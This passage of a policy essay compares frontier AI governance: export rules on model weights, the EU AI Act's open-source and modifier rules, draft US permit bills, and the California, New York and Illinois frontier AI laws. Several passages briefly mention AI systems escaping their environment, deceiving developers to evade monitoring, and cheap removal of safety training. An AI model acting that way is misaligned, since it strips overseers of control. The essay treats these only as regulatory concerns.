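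Publication was exempt, so Larkfield would have needed a license to send its weights to one foreign company but not to put them on the internet for everyone. The exemption follows from NTIA's advice of the previous July, though it looks perverse. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model usually has good commercial reasons to keep it secret, but the exemption was safe only as long as this remained true of the strongest models.

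Closed models above the 10^26 threshold were also exempt if they were weaker than the best open-weight model, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. The control would therefore have lapsed for each closed model as open ones caught up, without anyone changing the number. This design was cleverer than a fixed threshold, but it also meant that the release of one strong open-weight model in any country could have ended the control on many American models.

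Companies had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treats the announcement itself as a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case. On 19 November 2026, a new rule abolished the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule instead regulates the means of training models, by restricting chips in data centers that provide significant computing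 power to Chinese companies, among others.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act also favors publication by exempting some open models from one of its duties. A provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. If it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, it doesn't have to write the documentation. The other two duties remain, because weights don't show what text a developer used or whether it respected copyright.

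An open-weight model qualifies for the exemption only if its license lets anyone use, modify and pass it on. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude research-only licenses, for example, so some providers of open-weight models still have the full set of duties.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption entirely. If Larkfield published its model, trained with 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, under the most permissive license, it would still have all the duties of that class. The exemption should end there because it rests on transparency, which can replace a technical document but doesn't make a model less capable of harm.

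The Act's preamble acknowledges that some of these duties are hard to fulfill after publication. Larkfield can correct a flaw in the version on its own servers within a day. It can also publish a corrected version of an open model, but anyone can keep using the flawed one, so nearly all of the useful testing of open-weight models has to come before release. The Act does not require permission to publish, so Larkfield still decides whether to release a model.

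### When does a modifier become a provider?

Hacker and colleagues found two possible readings of the Act. In its guidelines, the Commission chose the one that depends on whether a modification changes the model's risks. Under the guidelines' indicative threshold, anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, a company in Lisbon that downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cross this threshold if it used more than 10^25 FLOP to train the model further.

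For the Lisbon company the line is

(1/3) × 3 × 10^25 = 10^25 FLOP.

The company would not take on the provider's duties with a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would with a run of 1.1 × 10^25. It would then have to meet the duties for systemic-risk models, because the original model is in that class.

If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Lisbon company's limit is therefore three times stricter if the developer publishes the weights but keeps the compute secret.

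Most customization falls far below either number. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research which found that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. For this model, 1 percent is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirty-third of what the rule requires. Since improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a modification that used little compute could make the model perform, on some tasks, like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP without making the Lisbon company a provider.

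Researchers have also undone a model's safety training at low cost while keeping most of its abilities, in experiments that Williams and colleagues describe. In another experiment, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened the safeguards by accident. Using a third of the original compute is a reasonable sign that someone has made a substantially new model, which is probably what the Commission wanted to know. But compute is a poor measure of whether a small change, deliberate or accidental, has made the old model dangerous.

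Several companies could also divide the work. If four companies in turn each add 9 × 10^24 FLOP and pass the model on, together they add more compute than the original run used, but none of them exceeds the threshold on its own.

### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

Williams and colleagues wrote before the guidelines came out, when the EU had not made clear which modifiers the Act covered. They suggest that a criterion should be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, difficult to game and not too broad. The one-third rule is narrow enough and fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor proxy for risk and easy to game. Breadth matters a great deal because the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and no regulator could supervise that many developers.

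A law could instead regulate modifiers directly, according to what they do. It could forbid fine-tuning on data about chemical or biological weapons, or require a modifier to show that its version still fits the original developer's safety argument. This would catch dangerous changes that take little compute, which the Commission's rule misses. But many modifiers would not know how to test for the risks, and malicious ones would not register.

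The other option is to put the duty on the original developer. It could vet customers before letting them fine-tune, watch for prohibited changes, or refuse modifications above a set share of the original compute (Williams and colleagues give 10 percent as an example). It could also test in advance what a modifier might achieve and leave a safety margin. Larkfield could do all of this for a model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer vet or watch anyone, and has only the advance testing and the margin to rely on. If applied seriously, this approach makes publishing the most capable models harder to justify, because the developer has to assume that somebody will remove every safeguard.

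A government could also add no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance and lawsuits under existing law. Williams and colleagues would start with guidance, expect that duties on the original developers will be necessary, and keep duties on modifiers for cases where the first two steps still leave an unacceptable risk. That order seems right for closed models, but for open ones it depends heavily on the original developer's judgment before release, since nobody else can act. Williams and colleagues also concede that there are surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm caused by a modified model, partly, they think, because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause.

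### How far behind are open-weight models?

Some figures are now available for NTIA's measurement. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The same month, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped a major coding leaderboard, and its developer promised to publish the weights within days.

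The National Law Review concludes that the gap is narrowing among the leading models. Two estimates for different models are weak evidence of a trend, but both put the gap at a matter of months. The gap for a particular dangerous skill may be wider or narrower than the gap in overall performance. The estimates also count from public release, although American developers may have used their models internally for some time before that.

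Suppose Larkfield releases a closed model in January that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. At these rates, an open model of similar overall ability appears between July and September. Good security for Larkfield's weights would give the owners of that software six to eight months to repair it. That is useful, and may be most of what rules on holding weights can achieve. If a license to publish took ten months to obtain, the median for a new drug, it would often arrive after someone abroad had published an equivalent model. If officials had measured strength by overall performance, the exemption in the abandoned export rule would also have ended the control on Larkfield's model within about six to eight months.

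### Should the law restrict publication?

The argument for restricting the release of model weights is that a mistaken release cannot be undone. Before release, a developer has to correctly judge everything the model can do and every improvement that other people might later make to it. If the possible harm is very large, a small chance of error can outweigh years of ordinary benefits.

Releasing model weights openly has considerable benefits. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internals and repeat each other's experiments without asking its developer. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* (2024) also cites benefits to competition, innovation and public safety. A small company can build on an open model for a tiny fraction of what training one would cost, and a supplier can't raise the price or withdraw the model.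 The research benefits alone would not settle whether to release weights openly, because a developer could give them to vetted laboratories under secure conditions. This would do less for competition, since the developer would choose who gets access.

Customers abroad have a further reason to want open weights. According to the National Law Review, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter in June 2026 requiring export licenses before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Most of the world lost access to Fable for about three weeks. Supporters of controls can cite this as proof that closed models remain governable after release, but it might also lead a customer abroad, such as a hospital in Rotterdam, to download a Chinese model instead.

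Many organizations already use Chinese models. In mid-2026 these models handled about 61 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for about 40 percent of new modified models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, so the first figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the market. An American ban on publishing model weights would not affect these models, but it would remove some of their competitors.

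Model weights available abroad weaken the case for restriction most when the American model is no better than what anyone can already download. A ban then somewhat burdens researchers and small companies and protects almost nobody. Foreign weights are a much weaker argument against restricting a model that would be the most capable open one in the world at, say, designing pathogens, because no model available abroad can yet do the same. A regulator could tell the two cases apart by testing each model against the best open weights on the relevant dangerous skill before release, but this again requires the tests that NTIA left for later.

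## Draft permit systems, 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, a finished text that any legislator may introduce. It would have required four separate permits, for the hardware, the training run, possession of a powerful model's weights, and deployment. Other drafters divided the permits differently. All of them had to address questions that the Senate proposals of 2023 left open, such as what an applicant must prove and what happens to a developer who never applies.

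### Four permits in one bill

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have created a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) argues that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risk, and that the government must be able to step in quickly in an emergency. *RTFB*, by the blogger Zvi, goes through the bill section by section and quotes many of its clauses.

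The bill sorts models into four classes of concern. A low-concern model has no capability likely to pose a major security risk, and the bill initially presumes this of any model whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of low-concern models have no duties. At 10^24 FLOP or more, a model is medium-concern unless it meets the test for a higher class. Its developer must register a training plan that gives the location, purpose and maximum compute, and then test the model every month. If the model scores 80 percent on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer must report the result and stop training, because the model now counts as high-concern.

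High-concern models have at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or are at or very near the frontier of AI development. Developers of models in this class or higher need permits, which come in four kinds.

| Permit | What it covers | What officials would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One collection of machines | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
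| Training | One system, with the features named in the application | Expected capabilities and why they are safe, a compute budget, plans for surprises and for preventing the model's escape |
| Weights | One set of weights | Protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final model for a specific set of users | Evidence that the model behaves as intended, plans to monitor it and shut it down, its usefulness for weapons or hacking |

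A substantial change requires a new application. If Larkfield decided halfway through training to add a feature that its application didn't mention, it would need another training permit.

The agency would have a year to define the fourth class, extremely high-concern models, and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying them. It would have to consider whether the developer has a mathematical proof that the model is safe, and whether the model is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Zvi expects that no model in this class could pass, at least with current methods, in which case the license would work as a ban.

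A panel of three randomly chosen judges would decide each application within 60 days, with help from outside technical experts. The panel would score the applicant's safety plans, insurance, reputation and record of predicting what its models can do, rather than check a fixed list of requirements. A rejected applicant could go to an appeals board and then to the courts. The agency's senior officials could not own AI stocks, and no one who had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years could hold those posts. These rules protect against regulatory capture, but they also exclude many of the people best able to judge an application.

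Existing systems are exempt, and developers of harmless systems can use a fast track with a form shorter than two pages. The bill's examples of harmless systems include weather forecasting, fraud detection, self-driving cars and image generators.

Training a model after being refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions or lying on an application would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Zvi points out that this is a poor incentive, because a developer who expected a refusal would risk less by not applying. Developers would also be strictly liable for harm. The president could declare an emergency for up to a year, during which the government could suspend permits, seize weights or halt all frontier development.

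A year later, the group published a narrower bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which exempts narrow systems and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Its main requirement is a deployment permit, which a developer could get only after independent auditors had certified its safeguards. A federal office would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion rents enough chips for about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 1,400 times the compute at which duties began in the 2024 bill.

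### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a permit system based mainly on the FAA's process for certifying aircraft types. The system would apply to any model whose developer plans to use more than a large amount of compute, for example the 10^26 FLOP in Biden's order. If Larkfield extended its run to 116 days, it would cross that threshold and need approval at two points.

Before training, Larkfield would apply for a training authorization. It would have to describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities will develop, and let the regulator verify its security. The regulator would monitor the training, during which the two would write the certification basis. In it, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet before release, and Larkfield would plan an experiment for each one. After training, Larkfield would run the experiments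 and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, Larkfield would get a deployment card setting out where and how it may offer the model and which safety measures it must maintain.

This sequence makes sense because nobody knows much about a model before it is trained. Officials would need only estimates at the first gate and could write the detailed requirements as the model is developed. The drawback is that the regulator drafts the test together with the company that has to pass it, and Boeing's role in certifying the 737 MAX is a reason to be wary of that arrangement.

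The deciding body could be an existing one, though the report describes a hypothetical new agency inside the Department of Energy. Models below the compute threshold need no approval. As sanctions, the regulator could refuse approval or order a recall. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to force recalls already controls release and is therefore an approval regulator "in all but name". By that argument, the European Commission has been close to one since August 2026, when it gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market.

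The report also describes how review periods grew longer in drug regulation. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans. A 1938 law then required evidence of safety before sale, but it gave officials only 60 days to reject a drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962. The Center for AI Policy's judges would have had 60 days, as in the 1938 law, for products that officials understand much less well than drugs.

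### Licenses for training, computing and applications

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would turn the national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three licenses. It would require a training license above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risk that match the promises companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul, including how they would shut down a system whose risks proved unacceptable.

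Cloud providers and data centers need a compute license if they operate above 10^17 FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and know who their customers are. This limit on computing speed is fairly low. A hundred chips like Larkfield's, which each perform 10^15 operations a second, are enough to reach it. A facility of that size would need more than three years at full speed to train a model at the 10^25 threshold. The compute license would therefore cover many operators that could never train a frontier model in a useful time, probably including some universities.

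Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application license. Approval would be automatic if the application didn't significantly increase the model's capabilities, so a hotel's booking assistant would get its license without a review. The hotel would still have to apply, and the regulator would have to determine which of many thousands of applications made a model significantly more capable. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown.

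Four bans apply even to models below the thresholds. They cover AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, AI for which nobody can make a convincing safety argument, AI that can escape its designated environment, and AI that improves or develops other AI. Larkfield's engineers would arguably break the last ban already, because they use their model to write code for the next one. Developers who violate a ban could lose their licenses and systems and face prosecution.

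### Caps and guarantees

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. The duties he proposes rise as a system approaches that combination. The most basic is to measure and report the compute used to train and run models. Less powerful or more specialized systems would face oversight in proportion to their risk. Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, while safe harbors from that liability would encourage more limited designs. Developers would have to provide extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before building the most dangerous systems.

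Hard caps on compute would also apply. Governments could enforce them partly through security features built into AI chips, which only a handful of companies make. National authorities would run the scheme first, and an international system would follow.

The guarantee is formally a condition for permission, but Aguirre also argues that superhuman general-purpose AI would be inherently uncontrollable. If he is right, no developer could give the guarantee, and the top tier of his scale amounts to a ban, like the extremely high-concern class in the 2024 bill. He would accept that result, since his essay argues against building such systems until people know how to control them.

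### A weather model and a virus model

Suppose a research center in Colorado plans to train a weather model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The model turns measurements of pressure and temperature into forecasts and can't hold a conversation or write code. Renting the chips would cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Suppose also that a startup with four employees uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP, costing about $350,000, to train a model on virus genomes. The model turns out to be good at suggesting changes that would make a virus spread more easily.

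| Scheme | Weather model | Virus model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | Somewhere between nothing and monthly tests | No duties at first |
| 2025 bill | Exempt | Exempt |
| *Certified Safe*, at 10^26 FLOP | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| ControlAI | Training license, and a compute license for the data center | No training license, though a ban might apply |
| Aguirre | Compute reporting and light oversight | Depends on how officials rate a narrow but dangerous system |

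Under the 2024 bill, the weather model is 30 times over the threshold for medium concern. Without an exception, the center would have to register its plan and test the model every month during training for skills it can't have, which the drafters did not intend. Green-Lowe, the group's director, writes in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts weather models, while Zvi describes the fast-track form for them. Either way, the burden is small. But Zvi's examples don't include a model of the same size that designs battery materials, so its developer would have to persuade officials that it was just as harmless.

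ControlAI's scheme is the strictest for the weather model. It allows automatic approval for applications but not for training, so the research center would have to write shutdown plans for the model. However, the brief says in one place that the regulator would supervise models above compute thresholds "and general intelligence benchmarks", which a weather model would never reach. The description of the training license mentions only compute. Legislators would have to choose between the two versions, and their choice would determine whether the center needs a license.

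The virus model mostly goes unnoticed. It meets the 2024 bill's definition of high-concern because it has a capability that could pose a major security risk. But the bill presumes that a model this small is low-concern, and since nobody has to test low-concern models, the agency might learn of the mistake only from an attack. Even if the bill's strict liability applied, a four-person startup could not pay for the damage from an epidemic. The 2025 bill exempts the model on two separate grounds, its low cost and its narrow scope.

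ControlAI's ban on systems without a safety argument might cover it. However, the brief defines that argument as a reason why the AI won't use its dangerous capabilities, which fits a system that acts on its own better than a tool used by a criminal. The compute license might also catch the startup, because a data center operator that has to know its customers might ask why one of them is working on virus genomes. But a facility with just under a hundred of Larkfield's chips would be too small to need a license, and it could train this model in about two months at full speed.

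Biden's order would have covered the virus model through its separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological data, although the startup would only have had to notify the government. A lower threshold for one kind of data is crude, but it would have done more to address this danger than any of the four permits in the 2024 bill.

### Objections to the thresholds and to the agency's discretion

Critics objected that the 2024 bill's duties began at too low a threshold, 10^24 FLOP. Renting the chips for a run of that size costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, which a small company can afford. Zvi, who supported most of the bill, also thought the threshold was too low. The drafters first pointed to the exemptions, then responded in the 2025 bill with the $1 billion criterion. This fully answers the complaint about small companies, but it ignores anything dangerous that costs less.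 The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) admits that the second bill was ambitious by the standards of Congress but calls it roughly the minimum needed to protect against catastrophe.

The objection to the agency's discretion is more serious. Because the panel may score an applicant's reputation, a developer could follow every rule and still be refused. Zvi worried that officials might use this power against people the government dislikes, or to keep out newcomers. A company would also have to spend heavily on a model without knowing what score it needed.

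Other clauses would have made it hard for Congress and the courts to overrule the agency. If Congress disapproves a federal rule, the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form. Under the bill, changing one important threshold by 20 percent would make it a different rule. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could reissue the rule at 8 × 10^23. If a rule made the definitions or scoring stricter, a court could weaken it or set it aside only on clear and convincing evidence that the agency had exceeded its authority or that the court's change would not pose major security risks. Zvi wanted the 20 percent clause removed.

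Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had ever read, and expanded on this in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Green-Lowe answered that Chilson had exaggerated the emergency powers, which would lapse after two months without the president's approval. Green-Lowe also said that open-source projects would pay no application fees and get fair treatment. Even without a fee, an open high-concern model would very likely be refused. By Zvi's count, a developer that publishes its weights fails five of the eight considerations for deployment, since it can't trace copies, stop changes or shut the model down.

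There is a reasonable case for some discretion, because developers can get around precise technical rules. A regulator that is not allowed to consider whether an applicant is acting in good faith therefore needs stricter rules for everyone. Governments can also gain discretion without a licensing statute. In 2026 the Center for American Progress argued that export controls on Anthropic's models had turned a voluntary federal framework into de facto licensing. A developer in that position might prefer the 2024 bill, with its 60-day deadline and two levels of appeal.

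Discretion would help little against foreign competition. A reader commenting on *RTFB* objected that the bill seemed to treat the United States as the only country with real computers. The bill would have developers explain how they will prevent use of their models in places without adequate AI safety laws, but this wouldn't affect models trained there. Aguirre's proposed compute caps address this better in principle, because the chips come from few suppliers, but they depend on international agreement.

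### Tests that do not exist yet

Every scheme eventually requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough. The 2024 bill's monthly tests rely on benchmarks, which can go out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* reports that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, a model trained before 2020 scored 32 percent, little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. By 2024 the best score was 90 percent. If the agency used a test like that for its 80 percent trigger, ordinary models would soon count as high-concern, but a much harder test might miss a dangerous one.

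The fast track relies on a model's purpose instead of testing, but purpose is a weak guide to what a model learns. Zvi quotes another reader of the bill, Jules Robins, who feared that a model built for a narrow task might pick up broad abilities. For example, a model trained to predict supply and demand might do best by learning a lot about how the world works.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges this weakness. The main obstacles it lists include writing a complete set of requirements for release and designing experiments that reliably show each one is met. It calls for urgent research to improve evaluations, clarify the conditions for release and better track compute before any approval system begins. The 2025 bill instead gives the task to independent auditors, which leaves open what they would measure.

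Two years after *Certified Safe*, the research was still unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a different federal blueprint, noted that the evaluation methods and certified assessors the blueprint relied on did not exist yet. The institute warned against passing the parts of such a law that can take effect quickly, especially the preemption of state laws, before the slower parts were ready. For a permit system, that would mean starting with the hardware and weights permits, because inspectors can already check locks and customer records, and adding the deployment permit once the agency has a test it can defend.

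## Rules that attach to the developer, from 2025

No legislature passed any of these permit systems. American states began passing frontier AI laws in September 2025, starting with California. These laws leave developers free to train and release models but put duties on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had published the main argument for regulating at this tier two months before California passed its law.

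### Why the company and not the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. A properly made pill doesn't become more dangerous if its maker later grows careless, so a drug regulator can concentrate on the product. A bank's product can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators monitor the bank. A widely used AI system is closer to the bank's product because attackers keep trying new methods, such as planting harmful text in the data for its next version. Its safety depends on how well the developer keeps watching for such attacks, which a test at release can't measure.

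Some dangers come from a combination of models. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has one model that can carry out long tasks on its own but has no secret information about pathogens, and a much weaker one trained on unpublished laboratory data. Each might pass its own safety test, but together they could be dangerous in ways that neither is alone. A rule that applies to the company could require Larkfield to control which of its systems can connect to each other.

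Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that model thresholds go out of date faster than company thresholds. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less compute than SB 1047's threshold. The list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly. A law could cover models with dangerous abilities instead of using a compute threshold, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring new duties.

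Company rules also cover internal deployment, such as a model that Larkfield never releases but uses to trade on financial markets. They also remove the need to define a "new" model. Larkfield might adjust its chatbot forty times a year, and a law that required a report for each new model would have to specify which changes made a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and separately on any big decision likely to add to them.

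### Spending or compute as the trigger

Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI models in the last calendar year, or plans to this year. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute.

They list a range of possible duties but endorse only some form of transparency. The lightest rules would require a developer to disclose how it trains and tests models and guards against insider threats. Moderate rules might require it to write a risk management plan, appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions. The strictest rules would resemble nuclear regulation, with site licenses, constant inspection and security clearances for staff.

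Three months earlier, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, speaking for themselves and not for the institute, had taken the other side. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) agreed with a working group advising Governor Newsom that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable to developer thresholds "at present". They argue that the distinctive problems of general-purpose models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. They agree with Heim and Koessler on the practical advantages of compute. They also argue that training compute remains useful even when models reason at run time, because with the same inference compute, the model with more training compute still tends to do better.

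They add that models often differ in compute by a factor of ten or more, so most developers will know whether they are above the threshold. This is a fair answer to the worry about how to count failed runs and synthetic data, except for developers near the threshold. Spending is no easier to count. Larkfield, for example, would have to decide whether to count the salary of an engineer who divides her time between the chatbot and the payroll system as AI research. Compute is the better way to identify models that deserve attention, but it is a poor guide to what the company should then do, because insider threats and stolen research aren't specific to any one model.

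A law can combine the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one that would cover any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and would then regulate the whole company. They call this a sensible intermediate step, and state legislators chose something close to it.

### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December, but only after the legislature had agreed to change it, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).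 She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's act on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

All three laws now use the same two criteria to classify developers. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. New York's amended act uses these criteria instead of the $100 million compute-cost criterion in the version Hochul signed in December.

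| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

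Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These incidents include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out attacks without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

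A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the California and New York frameworks are identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the Illinois transparency reports to 2028 as well, but the act's text delays only the framework and the audit.

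The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the framework to deal with models that get around oversight while the company uses them internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of such risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief had copied Larkfield's model but not yet used it, Illinois would not require a report, even though a warning would help most at that point. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

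### Do published promises restrain anyone?

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation. The three laws are so similar that Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suspects deliberate coordination. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national standard, since no large developer is likely to avoid all three states.

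The harshest criticism comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the California law sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments. A developer could comply by writing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed, because it required reasonable safety protocols. Amendments then brought the act into line with California's law.

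I think this criticism is right about the text, though a company that published such a framework would face consequences from customers, insurers and courts.

Illinois addresses verification by requiring each large developer, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer publishes the report with redactions. But the auditor checks compliance with the act and the developer's own framework, so a developer whose framework commits it to little can pass if it keeps those commitments.

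The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined at most $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois, while the EU's cap of 3 percent of turnover would allow a fine of $600 million.

### Filing is not licensing

One clause of an Illinois act imposes a duty to notify that closely resembles a license. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not its competence or the safety of its models, and the act has no approval step.

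The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of any company the clause applies to. The attorney general may be able to seek a further fine, but the act doesn't let the agency suspend a developer for poor safety.

California and New York don't license developers either, and none of the three states requires a developer to show that it is fit to build a frontier model. New York comes closest in its choice of regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also oversees banks and insurers. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but the $500 million threshold only determines which developers have the heavier duties.

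### What a real qualification would look like

British finance has had such a requirement for decades. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a crime to carry on a regulated activity, such as taking deposits, without authorization or an exemption. An applicant must show that it has adequate resources, a suitable business model, fit people in charge and a structure that regulators can supervise. It must keep meeting these conditions, and the regulator can withdraw its permission if it doesn't.

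For Larkfield, the equivalent conditions might be secure storage for the weights, enough money or insurance to pay for harm, and staff able to run serious tests. An official could check all of these before training, as with the security conditions of a development license.

In Britain, regulators must also approve senior managers before they take up their posts, under a regime that began with banks in 2016. The fit-and-proper test covers a person's honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so the regulator knows whom to question after a failure. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

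An AI law could apply the same test to the people who run security, direct safety testing and approve releases. Regulators could check their honesty much as they do in banking. Competence would be harder to judge, because no examination or career path yet shows that someone can tell whether a frontier model is safe.

New British banks can begin with a restricted authorization, which usually limits their total deposits to £50,000 for up to a year while they hire staff, raise capital and finish their systems. A new AI developer could likewise be allowed to train models with up to a fixed amount of compute, or to test a model only internally, until inspectors had seen its security working. This would ease the problem of the newcomer with nothing to sell, since it could build its product while it waited.

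Authorization doesn't guarantee good conduct. Northern Rock was an authorized bank when its customers queued to withdraw their savings in 2007, and the regulator found in its own review that it had supervised the bank poorly. A qualification is of little use unless someone keeps checking that the holder still meets it.

### Continuous supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Wills would make that continuous checking the main form of regulation. As Wills uses the term, supervision lets officials obtain private information without first opening an investigation, for example by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings and interviewing employees. They can then use their judgment to decide how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch.

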